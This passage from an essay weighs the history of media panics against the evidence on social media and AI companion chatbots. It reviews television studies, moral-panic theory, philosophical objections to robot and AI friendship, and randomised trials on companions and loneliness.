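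Gentzkow and Shapiro stress that their results cover only the effects of 1950s television in early childhood that lasted into adolescence. The results do not show whether television makes children violent or overweight in the short run. Later studies of other kinds of television did find losses. In Norway, cable brought commercial channels to some municipalities before others. Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed reported in 2019 that boys who had more exposure to these channels in childhood had lower cognitive ability and were less likely to finish high school. The effect seemed to come from light entertainment, and it was strongest for boys from educated families, as Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation would predict. They found no effect on girls' chances of finishing school.

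In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, showed almost nothing but entertainment and reached some towns earlier than others in the 1980s. Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, also in 2019, found that people with early access were more likely to vote for Berlusconi when he entered politics a decade later. Those who had watched Mediaset as children were less civic-minded as adults and did worse on cognitive measures. Critics had predicted that television would make people stupid, and there is some evidence from these two countries that it modestly lowered cognitive ability when undemanding programmes replaced something better.

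### Voters, neighbours and wives

Television's measured effects on adults were often ones that few early critics had worried about. In a 2006 study, Matthew Gentzkow used the staggered arrival of television in American cities to estimate that it accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall in voter turnout since the 1950s. People had switched from newspapers and radio, which carried more political news, and they came to know less about politics. The effect was greatest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered and television mostly ignored.

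Television reduced voter turnout by displacing newspapers, so a critic who studied only the programmes would have missed the effect. It may have displaced village social life in the same way. Benjamin Olken compared Indonesian villages where mountains blocked television signals to different degrees. People in villages with better reception participated less in social groups and trusted others less, although he found no sign that their villages were worse governed as a result.

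Other effects were benefits by most people's standards today. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed households in rural India as cable television reached some villages before others. They reported in 2009 that women in villages with cable became less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, less likely to prefer sons, and more likely to have a say in household decisions. These are survey answers, and some women may have learned from television which answers sounded modern. But women in villages with cable also had fewer children, which is harder to explain that way. In Brazil, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea found that fertility fell as a network famous for its soap operas expanded into new areas. The families in the soaps were much smaller than real ones, and parents in these areas were more likely to name their children after the characters.

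Eighteenth-century moralists said that women who read about a different sort of life would start to want it, and they would have been roughly right about television in Brazil and India. They would also have called the change ruin. Studies can measure whether a new medium changes how women live, but the change is a harm only if it leaves the women worse off, and the moralists tended not to ask whether it did.

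### What nobody measured

Researchers have found little support for the broad prediction that a new medium would ruin a generation's character. For novels, radio serials and comics, though, this is mostly because nobody ran a study that could have detected such an effect. Preston's young listeners grew up, and people stopped worrying about them without anyone establishing whether radio had made them more anxious. An alarm can fade because people checked and found nothing, or because they got used to the medium or began worrying about a newer one.

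Even the television studies, which compare places that got television early with places that got it late, can detect only effects that differed between the two. By 1960 most of the late American cities had caught up. Suppose television made all Americans slightly less patient, including people without a set, because shops, schools and politicians adjusted to an audience that expected to be entertained. Early and late cities would then have changed together, and the comparison would show no effect.

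Slow effects are also hard to judge. The oldest pupils in Gentzkow and Shapiro's study were about 17 when they took the tests, so the study could not show how television affected their marriages or old age. People who remember life before a medium arrived may be well placed to notice such changes, but they are also the most likely to think well of whatever they grew up with.

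## How much past false alarms should reassure us

People who defend a new technology often point out that earlier generations feared novels and the radio. The writer Jason Feifer does so in a 2022 extract from his book *Build for Tomorrow* on Future, a site run by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He advises readers to write down every new thing they expected to hate and came to love, and to reread the list when the next one worries them. Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

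1. Novels, radio, comics and television alarmed people.
2. Those alarms were mistaken.
3. AI companions, AI writing and generated media are the same sort of thing.
4. So the alarm about them is probably mistaken too.

People were clearly alarmed about older media, but it is less clear that they were mistaken, because researchers never tested most of their predictions and television had some bad effects that its critics missed. We would also need an argument that AI is similar to those media. Even if it is, and those alarms were false, how much they should reassure us would depend on the share of all past alarms that were false, which nobody has counted.

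### What "moral panic" assumes

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in 1972 with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a book about the British reaction to seaside fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. In his account, a group or event comes to seem a threat to society's values. Newspapers describe it in stereotypes, editors and politicians condemn it, experts propose remedies, and the concern fades, sometimes after new laws have been passed. Cohen called the people who are blamed "folk devils".

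David Garland's *On the Concept of Moral Panic* summarises the standard list of a moral panic's features, which comes from Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda. The features are concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, broad agreement that the threat is real, a reaction out of proportion to that threat, and volatility, meaning that the alarm flares up and can die down just as quickly. Garland thinks the list neglects the moral side of the reaction.

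A historian could identify most of these features of a moral panic from old newspapers, but judging disproportion also requires knowing the size of the threat. Anyone who argues that AI companions can't be very harmful because the fuss about them is a moral panic has therefore assumed the conclusion. Garland said in a 2007 talk that the term had become a standard way of deflating exaggeration in public debate. That is useful, but an exaggerated threat can still be serious. If a newspaper reports that an app has ruined a million lives when it has ruined ten thousand, the report is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but the app has still done terrible harm.

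Some sociologists doubt that anyone can measure whether the public's reaction to a danger is out of proportion. P. A. J. Waddington argued in 1986 that British street robberies really had been rising when scholars diagnosed a panic about mugging, and asked what a proportionate response would have looked like. Slačálek reviews such criticisms in *Morální panika a její kritici* and concludes that science cannot judge whether a reaction is proportionate. In *Moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode (2008) replies to such critics that they contradict themselves if they also call the public's fear a rational response to the danger. He is right, but critics can avoid the contradiction by claiming only that proportion cannot be measured.

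Goode's better answer is to compare harms. In 1966 the chairman of New Jersey's drug study commission called LSD a greater threat to the country than the Vietnam War. Alcohol also causes delusions and can permanently damage a fetus, yet it aroused far less outrage. Goode concludes that the reaction to LSD was disproportionate, without claiming that LSD was harmless. His comparison also shows that people can worry too little. He lists some warning signs of a panic, such as horror stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words like "epidemic" and "plague". These are good reasons to check a claim, but accurate warnings can also use words like "epidemic".

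### Why the alarms keep returning

Orben calls the pattern a Sisyphean cycle, after the Greek king who had to push a boulder uphill for ever. It has four stages.

In the first, a technology becomes popular, especially with children, and people link it to a trend that already worries them. Many also believe that technology changes society and that society can do little about it. In one study, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

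Politicians then take up the cause. Standing up to a technology company on behalf of children wins good headlines and is easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools. But they leave scientists to find answers, and fund the research.

In the third stage, the scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from one device to the next. They first ask whether the technology harms children in general, and only later find that the effect depends on the child, the content and the reason for using it. In 1941, researchers were already studying how radio affected children of different ages. Ten years later, one researcher complained that "we seem to go through the same stages" with every new technology. In the last stage, a newer technology arrives before the research is finished, and people start worrying about that instead.

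If Orben is right, almost any popular technology will cause alarm, so alarm is only weak evidence of harm, though it isn't evidence of safety either. Orben thinks it is only a matter of time before somebody invents a technology that is really harmful. Her view that research never accumulates seems slightly too gloomy, because economists learned to study television by comparing places that got it early with places that got it late, and others have since used the same method on broadband.

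She also borrows a problem from David Collingridge's work on the control of technology. While a technology is new, nobody knows its side effects. By the time they appear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are flexible and easy to correct, and continuing to check each policy after adopting it.

Orben and Matias (2025) argue in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that companies make the delay worse. According to the University of Cambridge's description of their argument, companies release products widely but spend too little on safety research, leaving it to independent scientists with less money and poor access to data. Good evidence therefore arrives late, governments struggle to regulate without it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Products may also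 change every week, so a study can be out of date before it appears.

Orben and Matias want researchers to test safer designs while still gathering evidence of harm. In their "minimum viable evidence" approach, a panel would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing, and would require less when a company obstructs research. Testing is easier to defend than banning a product on the same evidence, because a test can show that the worry was unfounded. Orben and Matias also propose public registries where people can report harms, like those for car crashes. A registry could reveal a new kind of harm quickly but, like Wertham's case notes on comics, couldn't show how common the harm is, since people who are doing fine have no reason to report.

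### How far an alarm should move anyone

An alarm proves little either way, as some invented numbers show. Suppose 20% of new media do serious harm, and people raise the alarm about 95% of the harmful ones and 80% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 new media, 200 are harmful, and 190 of those cause alarm. The other 800 are harmless, but 640 of them cause alarm too. So 190 of the 830 alarms, or about 23%, are justified, which is barely above the 20% chance of harm before anyone complained.

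Someone could object that 77% of the alarms were false, which sounds reassuring. But 80% of the media were harmless to begin with. The reassurance comes from that figure and not from the false alarms. (A lack of alarm would be more informative. Only 10 harmful media and 160 harmless ones pass without complaint, so the chance of harm in that group is about 6%.)

Suppose researchers study all the media that caused alarm and get a worrying result for 95 of the 190 harmful ones (50%) and 64 of the 640 harmless ones (10%). The result is five times as likely for a harmful medium as for a harmless one, so it raises the chance that a medium is harmful from 23% to about 60%. A result that was five times as likely for a harmless medium would lower the chance to about 6%.

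History therefore gives people a starting estimate of the risk, but one good study can change it a lot. If 2 out of 10 past media did serious harm, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to about 51%, because ten cases are so few. The estimate also depends on which ten media people choose to count.

### Novels, or slot machines and cigarettes

A list of novels, radio, comics and television will suggest a low rate of harm, and adding slot machines and cigarettes will raise it. If half the products on the list were harmful, the same calculation would put the chance of harm at 54% after an alarm and 86% after the worrying study.

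The best comparison depends on how the harm is supposed to happen. If the fear is that people will pick up bad ideas or waste their evenings, novels and radio are good precedents. If the fear is that the seller earns more when customers find it hard to stop, slot machines are closer. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* quotes a senior data scientist at Meta who worried that the company was making its product more addictive and compared its unpredictable rewards to those of slot machines. Another Meta researcher warned that hiding unwelcome findings would resemble what tobacco companies did. These remarks come from lawsuits, and the people who selected them wanted to make the companies look bad, so they don't show what most employees thought, but they do show that some insiders made the comparison too.

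The three AI practices may need different precedents. An app that charges a monthly fee for an affectionate companion has something in common with a slot machine, but a program that drafts one condolence note has very little. A generated song is more like an ordinary recording, though an endless feed of generated videos might not be.

People also remember past alarms selectively. Writers keep retelling the story of Mary Preston's young radio addicts because it is funny. King James I of England attacked smoking in 1604 as dangerous to the lungs, but his warning isn't remembered as a panic, because he was right. Sometimes a warning prevents the harm that would have proved it correct. Feifer's list is selective too, since it includes only fears that turned out to be wrong.

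AI companions also differ from novels and radio because they respond to each user. Every reader of *Werther* got the same book, and a radio broadcast didn't change for the child listening to it. McLean's *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts* describes products that reply at once, remember details about the user and adapt to the user's emotions. Such a product could be good for one person and terrible for another, and an average over both would look like no effect. Adapting isn't bad in itself, since a chatbot that detected distress could suggest phoning a sister. Its effect depends on what the company trains the product to achieve, which McLean thinks is mostly to keep people talking.

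Friends, salesmen, priests and confidence tricksters have always replied to what people say to them, so they are also fair precedents for AI that does. Their record is too mixed to reassure or alarm us.

### Social media as the live test

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that childhood moved from play to phones between about 2010 and 2015, and that this was the main cause of a rise in anxiety, depression and self-harm among teenagers, especially girls. *Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026) collects the objections of six researchers, including Orben and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski. The weakest objection, for the reasons above, is that the concern about phones is "a recurring moral panic". The others are about evidence, including that correlation isn't causation, that the measured effects are tiny, and that the international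 data don't fit Haidt's account.

The research on violent video games, which Ferguson (2026) describes in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health*, is a better precedent than radio. Most studies once linked the games to aggression, but newer ones, whose researchers had fixed their plans in advance, did not find the effect. If studies done during an alarm lean towards finding harm, a worrying result is weaker evidence than the five to one in the example.

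The two sides often cite evidence that seems to conflict. Future reports that in Orben's analysis, technology use accounted for less than half a percent of the difference in young people's well-being, about as much as eating potatoes. After Babel, which Haidt runs, cites Yvonne Kelly and colleagues, who studied 10,904 British 14-year-olds in 2019. Depression was about twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for under an hour.

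Both findings can be true. Suppose a tenth of teenagers are heavy users, and 20% of them are depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed, yet heavy use accounts for only about 0.9% of the variation in who is depressed. A small percentage therefore doesn't prove that heavy users are safe. Haidt and his co-author Zach Rausch add that critics shrink the effect further by combining email with social media and adults with teenage girls. Neither figure shows that heavy use causes depression, since depressed teenagers may spend longer online.

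Randomised trials can show causes, but they have not settled the question. According to After Babel, a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 trials found "substantial declines" in symptoms such as depression and anxiety when people cut back on social media. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, describes a 2025 meta-analysis, also of 32 trials, as showing a modest average gain in well-being, with estimates that varied by outcome. Participants also know whether they have cut back, and many have heard that social media is bad for them. They may therefore expect to feel better, so alarm about social media could itself produce part of the result.

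The newest trials found no benefit from limiting social media. Dolan reports four experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues with more than 870 young adults, which asked people to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. In the first three, participants started at nearly three hours a day. Most broke the limit, and those who were supposed to cut back reduced their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. The experiments are good evidence that telling people to cut back doesn't help much, but they barely test what would happen if people went from three hours to half an hour.

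Trials on individuals would also miss any harm that works through the group. A student who quits social media alone may be left out, but if a whole school quit, the students might spend more time together. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that summaries of the research tend to give more weight to trials than to observational studies and to conclude that people worry too much.

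Comparisons between places that got fast internet early and late can pick up group effects. According to After Babel, mental health worsened as broadband spread in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, particularly among young women and girls. This is probably the strongest evidence for Haidt's claim. But fast internet also brought games, pornography and streaming, so these studies can't show that social media was to blame. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe over 15 years, but elsewhere their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', although social media is just as common there. This is a difficulty for any simple version of Haidt's claim. Perhaps social media's effect, like television's, depends on what it replaces.

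Expert reviews of the same question can draw on very different evidence. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on social media and teenage mental health that had reached different conclusions. Less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

Courts and governments have already acted on social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young plaintiff, and a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety. Verdicts about one person's harm or one company's conduct can be right whether or not social media explains a national trend. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025. The ban might have been a useful experiment, but Xinhua's *Australia's social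 media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that three months later more than 85% of under-16s in a study of 408 adolescents were still using those platforms. Holt's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (2026) adds that children's use of AI chatbots did not change significantly.

The argument has also turned to whether Jonathan Haidt's critics were paid. boyd (2026), in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, writes that court documents show Meta trying to stir up academics against Haidt, and that many of his critics knew nothing about it. Odgers (2026), in *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, says that Meta has never funded her research or approached her to shape what she says. Meta's efforts are a reason to check who paid for a study, but they don't make the critics' statistical points wrong.

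The evidence for some harms doesn't depend on this dispute. In Meta's own survey, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances there in the previous week. Staff at Snap, which makes Snapchat, counted about 10,000 user reports of sexual extortion a month. There is strong evidence that these platforms have endangered some children, though we still don't know how much of the rise in teenage depression they caused. Someone who dismissed all concerns about them because people once feared the radio would have overlooked the blackmail of children.

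Haidt and Rausch apply the precedent to AI companions in their introduction to McLean's article. They argue that many of the same companies are building chatbots for children and have not earned anyone's trust. A company's own record is better evidence about its next product than the history of the novel, though it doesn't help parents judge a companion app from a different firm. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue in *From social media to artificial intelligence* that researchers should fix the faults of social media research before they repeat them with AI. Orben suggested to Feifer guessing what people will be worrying about in five or ten years and starting to collect data before then.

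## Is an AI companion bad because it is not a real friend?

Some objections to AI companions don't depend on data about their effects. The sister could learn that her brother sleeps well and sees his friends as often as ever, and still feel that something is wrong with confiding in a thing that can't care about him. A philosopher made a careful version of this objection to robot dogs more than twenty years ago.

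### It feels nothing

The dog was AIBO, a robot that Sony advertised as a companion with "real emotions and instincts". It understood up to 50 spoken commands, and about 90,000 people had bought one. Some robot designers hoped that such machines could keep lonely old people company. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, called this goal misguided and unethical. His argument goes roughly like this:

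1. A robot dog has no experiences, so it can't love its owner or share anything with him.
2. Affection makes a life better only if it is for something that deserves it.
3. So affection for a robot dog does not make its owner's life better.
4. The owner can love the robot as he would a real dog only if he believes, at least subconsciously, that it loves him back.
5. People have a duty to themselves, though a weak one, to see the world accurately.
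6. So anyone who makes or gives a robot dog, intending or foreseeing this attachment, wrongs the owner.

A chatbot is much better company than AIBO, but that doesn't affect Sparrow's argument, which he says would stop applying only if a robot had a real personality. He doesn't object to robot dogs as toys, and thinks giving one to an ageing relative is like giving them a television. But he says that if comfort were all that mattered, it would be simpler to give lonely old people opiates.

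Sparrow's view isn't status quo bias. He would presumably be glad if people loved machines less than they do now, so he passes the reversal test. His view would also hold if every home had always had a robot dog and living dogs were the new invention, because only the living dogs would be pleased to see their owners.

The argument is weaker when applied to one-sided attachments that people already accept. Sparrow can allow for pets, because he thinks dogs have experiences and can return affection. But Anne Frank addressed her diary to an imaginary friend called Kitty, and people don't think less of her for it. People also cry over characters in novels without believing the characters exist. Rodogno's *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* uses the philosophy of such emotions to argue that affection for a robot pet need not be sentimental. If he is right, an owner can love a robot dog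 without any false belief, and the charge of self-deception fails.

Sparrow could reply that readers don't arrange their evenings around Anna Karenina for years. Prayer is a better comparison, because many people confide in God every night for a lifetime. If there is no God, on Sparrow's argument their love has added nothing to their lives. Some atheists would accept that. Others would say the comfort was worth having anyway, and they should say the same about a chatbot unless they can point to a difference, such as the congregation that usually comes with prayer.

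### Whether knowing it is software removes the deception

People who use companion apps generally know that they are talking to software. Sparrow expected this, which is why he described the mistake as subconscious. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, use the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word "alief" for an automatic response that conflicts with what a person believes, as when someone on a glass floor high above the ground trembles while knowing that it will hold. The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* describes an owner, Ms Boutchia, who knew her robot dog had no feelings but felt so guilty about selling it that she turned down a buyer with $850.

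Neither the person on the glass floor nor Boutchia was deceived. Strong feelings are poor evidence of a false belief, and people's plans are better evidence. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user of the companion app Replika who knew it was a program but had stopped talking to it for a day out of worry. The user feared that if the conversations ever ended, the companion would curl up alone forever. By then the user was no longer sure that it couldn't suffer, and this doubt had begun to affect the user's decisions. A company that lets its product describe itself as afraid of deletion shares the blame when this happens.

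Users can also know that a companion is software with no feelings and still be badly mistaken about who will learn what they tell it. Muldoon and Parke cite a Mozilla Foundation review of 11 romantic chatbots and say that more than 90% of them sold users' data.

Some people don't know that their companion is a machine, or can't keep it in mind. Dance of Reason (2016), a philosophy blog, recommends robots that are unlikely to fool confused patients, such as Paro, a robot seal. Few people have met a seal, whereas a patient might mistake a realistic robot baby for a real one. The objection that companions deceive people is strong in that case but weak for most app users. Knox and colleagues count deception as a harm in itself, but a patient who is happier with the baby isn't worse off in any obvious way. She may still have been wronged, as the widow was by her condolence note.

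### It can't be a friend in return

In a post for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, the philosopher John Danaher tells the story of Boomer, a bomb disposal robot that was destroyed in Iraq. The soldiers who had worked with Boomer gave it a funeral with a 21-gun salute. Danaher sets out the case against calling such a bond friendship, using Aristotle's distinction between friends who are useful to each other, friends who enjoy each other's company, and friends who share values and make each other better people:

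1. The last and best kind of friendship requires shared values, honesty about oneself, equality and a variety of time spent together.
2. A robot can't meet all these conditions.
3. So a robot can't be this kind of friend.

Danaher replies that nobody can see into a friend's mind. We judge whether our friends care about us by how they behave, so a robot that behaved just as well would qualify too. In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), he concludes that it is reasonable to regard robots as friends in Aristotle's best sense.

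Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, answers that behaviour isn't our only evidence that someone has feelings. I know that I have feelings, and other people are built like me. Even a flawless performance doesn't convince me that an actor is grieving, because I know he is acting. Prvulovich thinks we know something similar about language models, which learn statistical patterns in text and predict what comes next. He is right that this counts against taking a chatbot's affection at face value. His claim that such processes are the wrong materials for feeling is less convincing, since there is no settled account of what the right materials are.

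Other philosophers relax the definition. In *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It*, Ryland (2021) argues that friendship comes in degrees and that people can already have some degree of it with robots. Nick Munn and Dan Weijers require good intentions but not feelings. Prvulovich also criticises their account, objecting that a nurse can have good intentions towards a patient without being a friend, and that part of the appeal of friendship is that somebody has singled you out. In *Can humans be friends with social robots?*, Hornsby (2025) argues that present robots cannot be friends because love and recognition have to be mutual, but allows that some relationships with them are "quasi-friendships".

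The critics seem to have the stronger argument about whether an AI companion counts as a friend. But Danaher also replies that a relationship can be worth having without being the best kind of friendship, which makes this matter less. He says that if his tennis partner lied about his own job and family, their games would be just as enjoyable. So even if an AI companion is not a friend, it doesn't follow that it harms the person.

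To conclude that an AI companion is bad because it is not a real friend, a critic has to add that companions cut people off from real friends. Danaher considers two ways this could happen. Old people could lose human contact if robots took over their care, or people could get used to shallow relationships and begin to treat their friends the same way. He thinks the first is fanciful because nobody would force anyone to see only robots. But a care home that replaced half its staff with robots would reduce its residents' human contact without forcing anyone. He also suggests that robots could improve friendships by making them more equal. For instance, a father might get on better with his daughter if she no longer had to lift him out of the bath. These are all predictions, and only evidence can show which are true.

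### One-sided bonds with broadcasters

Jean King began broadcasting from Dayton, Ohio, as "Lonesome Gal" in the late 1940s, according to the UMKC archive of old radio. For 15 minutes she spoke as if to a single listener. In *Why Can't We Be Friends*, an essay on podcasts, Brendan Mackie quotes a monologue in which she tells this listener, her imaginary boyfriend, that she is always thinking about him.

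In 1956, the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl gave the name "para-social interaction" to an audience's sense of a conversation with a performer. According to Hippel's *Parasoziale Interaktion* (2003), they saw the lack of real mutuality as the crucial difference from ordinary social life. Viewers can choose among the relationships on offer, or leave at any time, but can't change them, and the performer has to guess how viewers are responding.

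Mackie says Horton and Wohl saw lonely viewers as naive people duped by cynical producers. Hippel, by contrast, says they thought viewers' one-sided bonds were normal and usually added to people's other relationships, replacing them only in extreme cases. He complains that later researchers often mistook the extreme cases for the whole phenomenon. Hippel's reading is probably more reliable, because he works closely through Horton and Wohl's text and documents how others have misreported it. He adds that one advantage of these bonds is that viewers don't have to worry about the impression they are making.

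A chatbot is in some ways less one-sided than a broadcast, because it answers and the user can change the subject. When his dissertation was going badly, Mackie used to listen to a comedy podcast under the bedcovers, and he felt that the hosts could be his friends, though they had no idea he existed. He thinks fans want the performer to recognise them as individuals, and that the programmes keep arousing this wish without satisfying it. A chatbot would have asked about the dissertation, though it would not have thought about him between conversations, just as Lonesome Gal did not think about her listener.

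An AI companion also gives its user nobody to look after. Sparrow argues that a dog's demands are part of what makes owning one rewarding, since kindness is possible only towards something with needs. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes online commenters who look forward to a pet that needs no walks and leaves no mess. The reversal test challenges Sparrow's argument, because few owners want dogs to be more trouble than they are. But people have long bred dogs to suit their households and can choose an easy or difficult breed, so it would be no coincidence if the present amount of trouble were about right.

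Whether caring for a machine has any value is less clear. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development (2022)* argues that a robot can't be a child's friend in Aristotle's best sense but can help the child practise virtues. Sparrow argues in *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots* that cruelty to a robot is a vice but kindness to one is not a virtue. Both could be right, because a child who bandages a doll may be learning to be kind without yet being kind.

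### It never says no

The sociologist Sherry Turkle has long worried that people will come to prefer machines to friends. Muldoon and Parke draw on her work, and their version of the worry can be put like this:

1. Friends are sometimes busy, disappointing or critical, while companies design companions to be always available and to agree.
2. Honest criticism and conflict help people to grow and to get on with others.
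3. People who rely on a companion will get less of both and lose the ability to cope with them.
4. So relying on a companion makes people worse at friendship.

The sister probably doesn't want her brother's friends to criticise him more than they do, so she has to defend the present amount of disagreement in his life. She can fairly answer that people tend to avoid friends who nag and stop trusting friends who flatter, so the amount of criticism between old friends has had years to settle. The company also adjusts the chatbot's manner, but it may be doing so to make conversations longer.

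Diaries and dogs never criticise their owners. But a chatbot, unlike a diary, may take the brother's side and tell him that he was right to be angry with his sister. Her objection is therefore to flattery, which people condemned long before computers. Plutarch wrote an essay on how to tell a flatterer from a friend.

The objection that AI companions are too agreeable is about their design, which companies could change. A company could train a companion to disagree, and there is some demand for this. Muldoon and Parke describe a study in which men who enjoyed "training" Replika girlfriends also wanted them to be a little sassy. Muldoon and Parke worry that such men will expect women to be equally accommodating. This worry and the claim that users lose the ability to cope with criticism are both predictions about behaviour, so they need evidence.

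### It turns intimacy into a product

"Cruel companionship" is Muldoon and Parke's term for a situation in which lonely people become attached to a product that can't give them what they need. They adapt it from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's "cruel optimism", the pursuit of something that promises happiness but gets in its way. Their argument has five steps:

1. Lonely people turn to companions because they need mutual care.
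2. A companion can't provide this, because it has no understanding, needs or body.
3. The company earns more when users stay longer and grow more attached.
4. So the company profits from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve.
5. Users who become attached stop looking for relationships that would meet their need.

Whether a company profits from longer conversations depends on how people pay. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate that companion apps earn about three cents an hour from subscriptions, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. At those rates, a man who talks for an hour a night would bring in about $11 a year now and $55 with advertising. Under a flat subscription, the company gains from a longer conversation only if it makes him less likely to cancel, whereas with advertising it earns money from every extra hour. Some apps already sell intimate messages individually,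 for example by sending a locked voice message with a note about how intimate it feels to send one.

People accept many kinds of paid closeness, including therapy, even though a therapist also earns more from a patient who never gets better. But therapists answer to professional rules, and their patients can complain about them. Muldoon and Parke stress that the makers of a companion can change its personality whenever they like, which a breeder can't do to a dog after selling it. When the company behind Replika briefly removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some users were so distressed that moderators of online forums posted suicide prevention information.

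Danaher asks how a robot that serves its manufacturer would differ from a human friend who betrays you, since such betrayals are common. It may not differ much, but people condemn human friends who do this, so the comparison supports the objection. The remaining objection is to manipulation and control, and it would apply equally to a human companion whose employer wrote the script. Researchers can check how often companies manipulate or control users. Muldoon and Parke say that this dynamic doesn't affect every user, and they leave out general-purpose chatbots because the companies that make them have different incentives.

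### What no trial can settle

Their claim that a companion can't meet a lonely person's needs is different, because they hold that it is true whatever the user feels. If a man in a trial reported that he was no longer lonely, they could say that he had settled for too little, and a questionnaire couldn't disprove that. A trial can't test Sparrow's claim that affection for a machine adds nothing to a life, for the same reason. In the experience machine studies, most people gave some weight to whether a relationship was real, which is a reason to take these claims seriously.

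Even if Sparrow is right, something can add nothing to a life without making it worse. Suppose the brother and his neighbour have equally good friends and sleep equally well. The brother spends an hour a night with his chatbot, and the neighbour spends it watching television. If the brother treats the chatbot as entertainment, Sparrow's argument gives him no more reason to stop than it gives the neighbour. But if, at eighty, the brother counted the chatbot among those who had loved him, he would be wrong about something most people care about a great deal, even if he were content.

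## Whether AI companions displace people, create dependence or cause serious harm

Even if nothing is wrong in principle with the brother's hour a night, it may harm him. It could take time he would have given to friends, or he could come to depend on it. The company could use the chatbot to manipulate him. In a few lawsuits, parents say that a chatbot contributed to their child's death. These are claims about what happens to users, so researchers can test them, but the results depend heavily on how long a study lasted and what it compared the chatbot with.

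### Relief after fifteen minutes

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, chatting online with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after. Loneliness fell by about 7 points among people who talked to either the companion or the stranger and by 3 among those who watched YouTube, and it rose by 5 among those who did nothing.

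The groups were small (54 people talked to the companion and 37 watched YouTube), partly because half of the 601 recruits failed a comprehension check. The results held when the researchers included those people. The claim that companions beat YouTube is less certain, because the YouTube group's 3-point fall only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and might have reached it in a larger group.

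A later experiment with 1,381 people tested why chatbots relieve loneliness. Everyone talked to a chatbot built on the same OpenAI model, but with different instructions. A warm companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, a formal assistant lowered it by 2.1, and a chatbot limited to grammar, sums and unit conversions made no difference. People also felt more heard by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the warmth that worries critics.

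When people talked to the companion every day for a week, their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after it. But the relief didn't build up over the week. Loneliness fell by about 0.9 points a day among these users and by 1.4 points a day among people who only filled in the daily questionnaire. In a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) describes the relief as acute rather than durable. Painkillers also give temporary relief, which is a problem only if people take them instead of seeing a doctor.

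### Trials lasting several weeks

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in their answers to a questionnaire about their social lives, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company than the word-game players after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

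With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. It is good evidence against a large effect over three weeks, but provides little evidence about a modest one. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better on the questionnaire about their social lives. Users' accounts of what a companion has done for them may therefore be unreliable, even when sincere.

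Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested a chatbot against a human texting partner, a tougher comparison than word games. The University of British Columbia describes their study in a press release, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The researchers assigned each of 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

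Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Talking to Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal, although it left students in a less negative mood. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. Li thinks Sam may not have reduced loneliness because students had no chance to look after someone else. This explanation fits Sparrow's point about dogs, though the trial did not test it directly.

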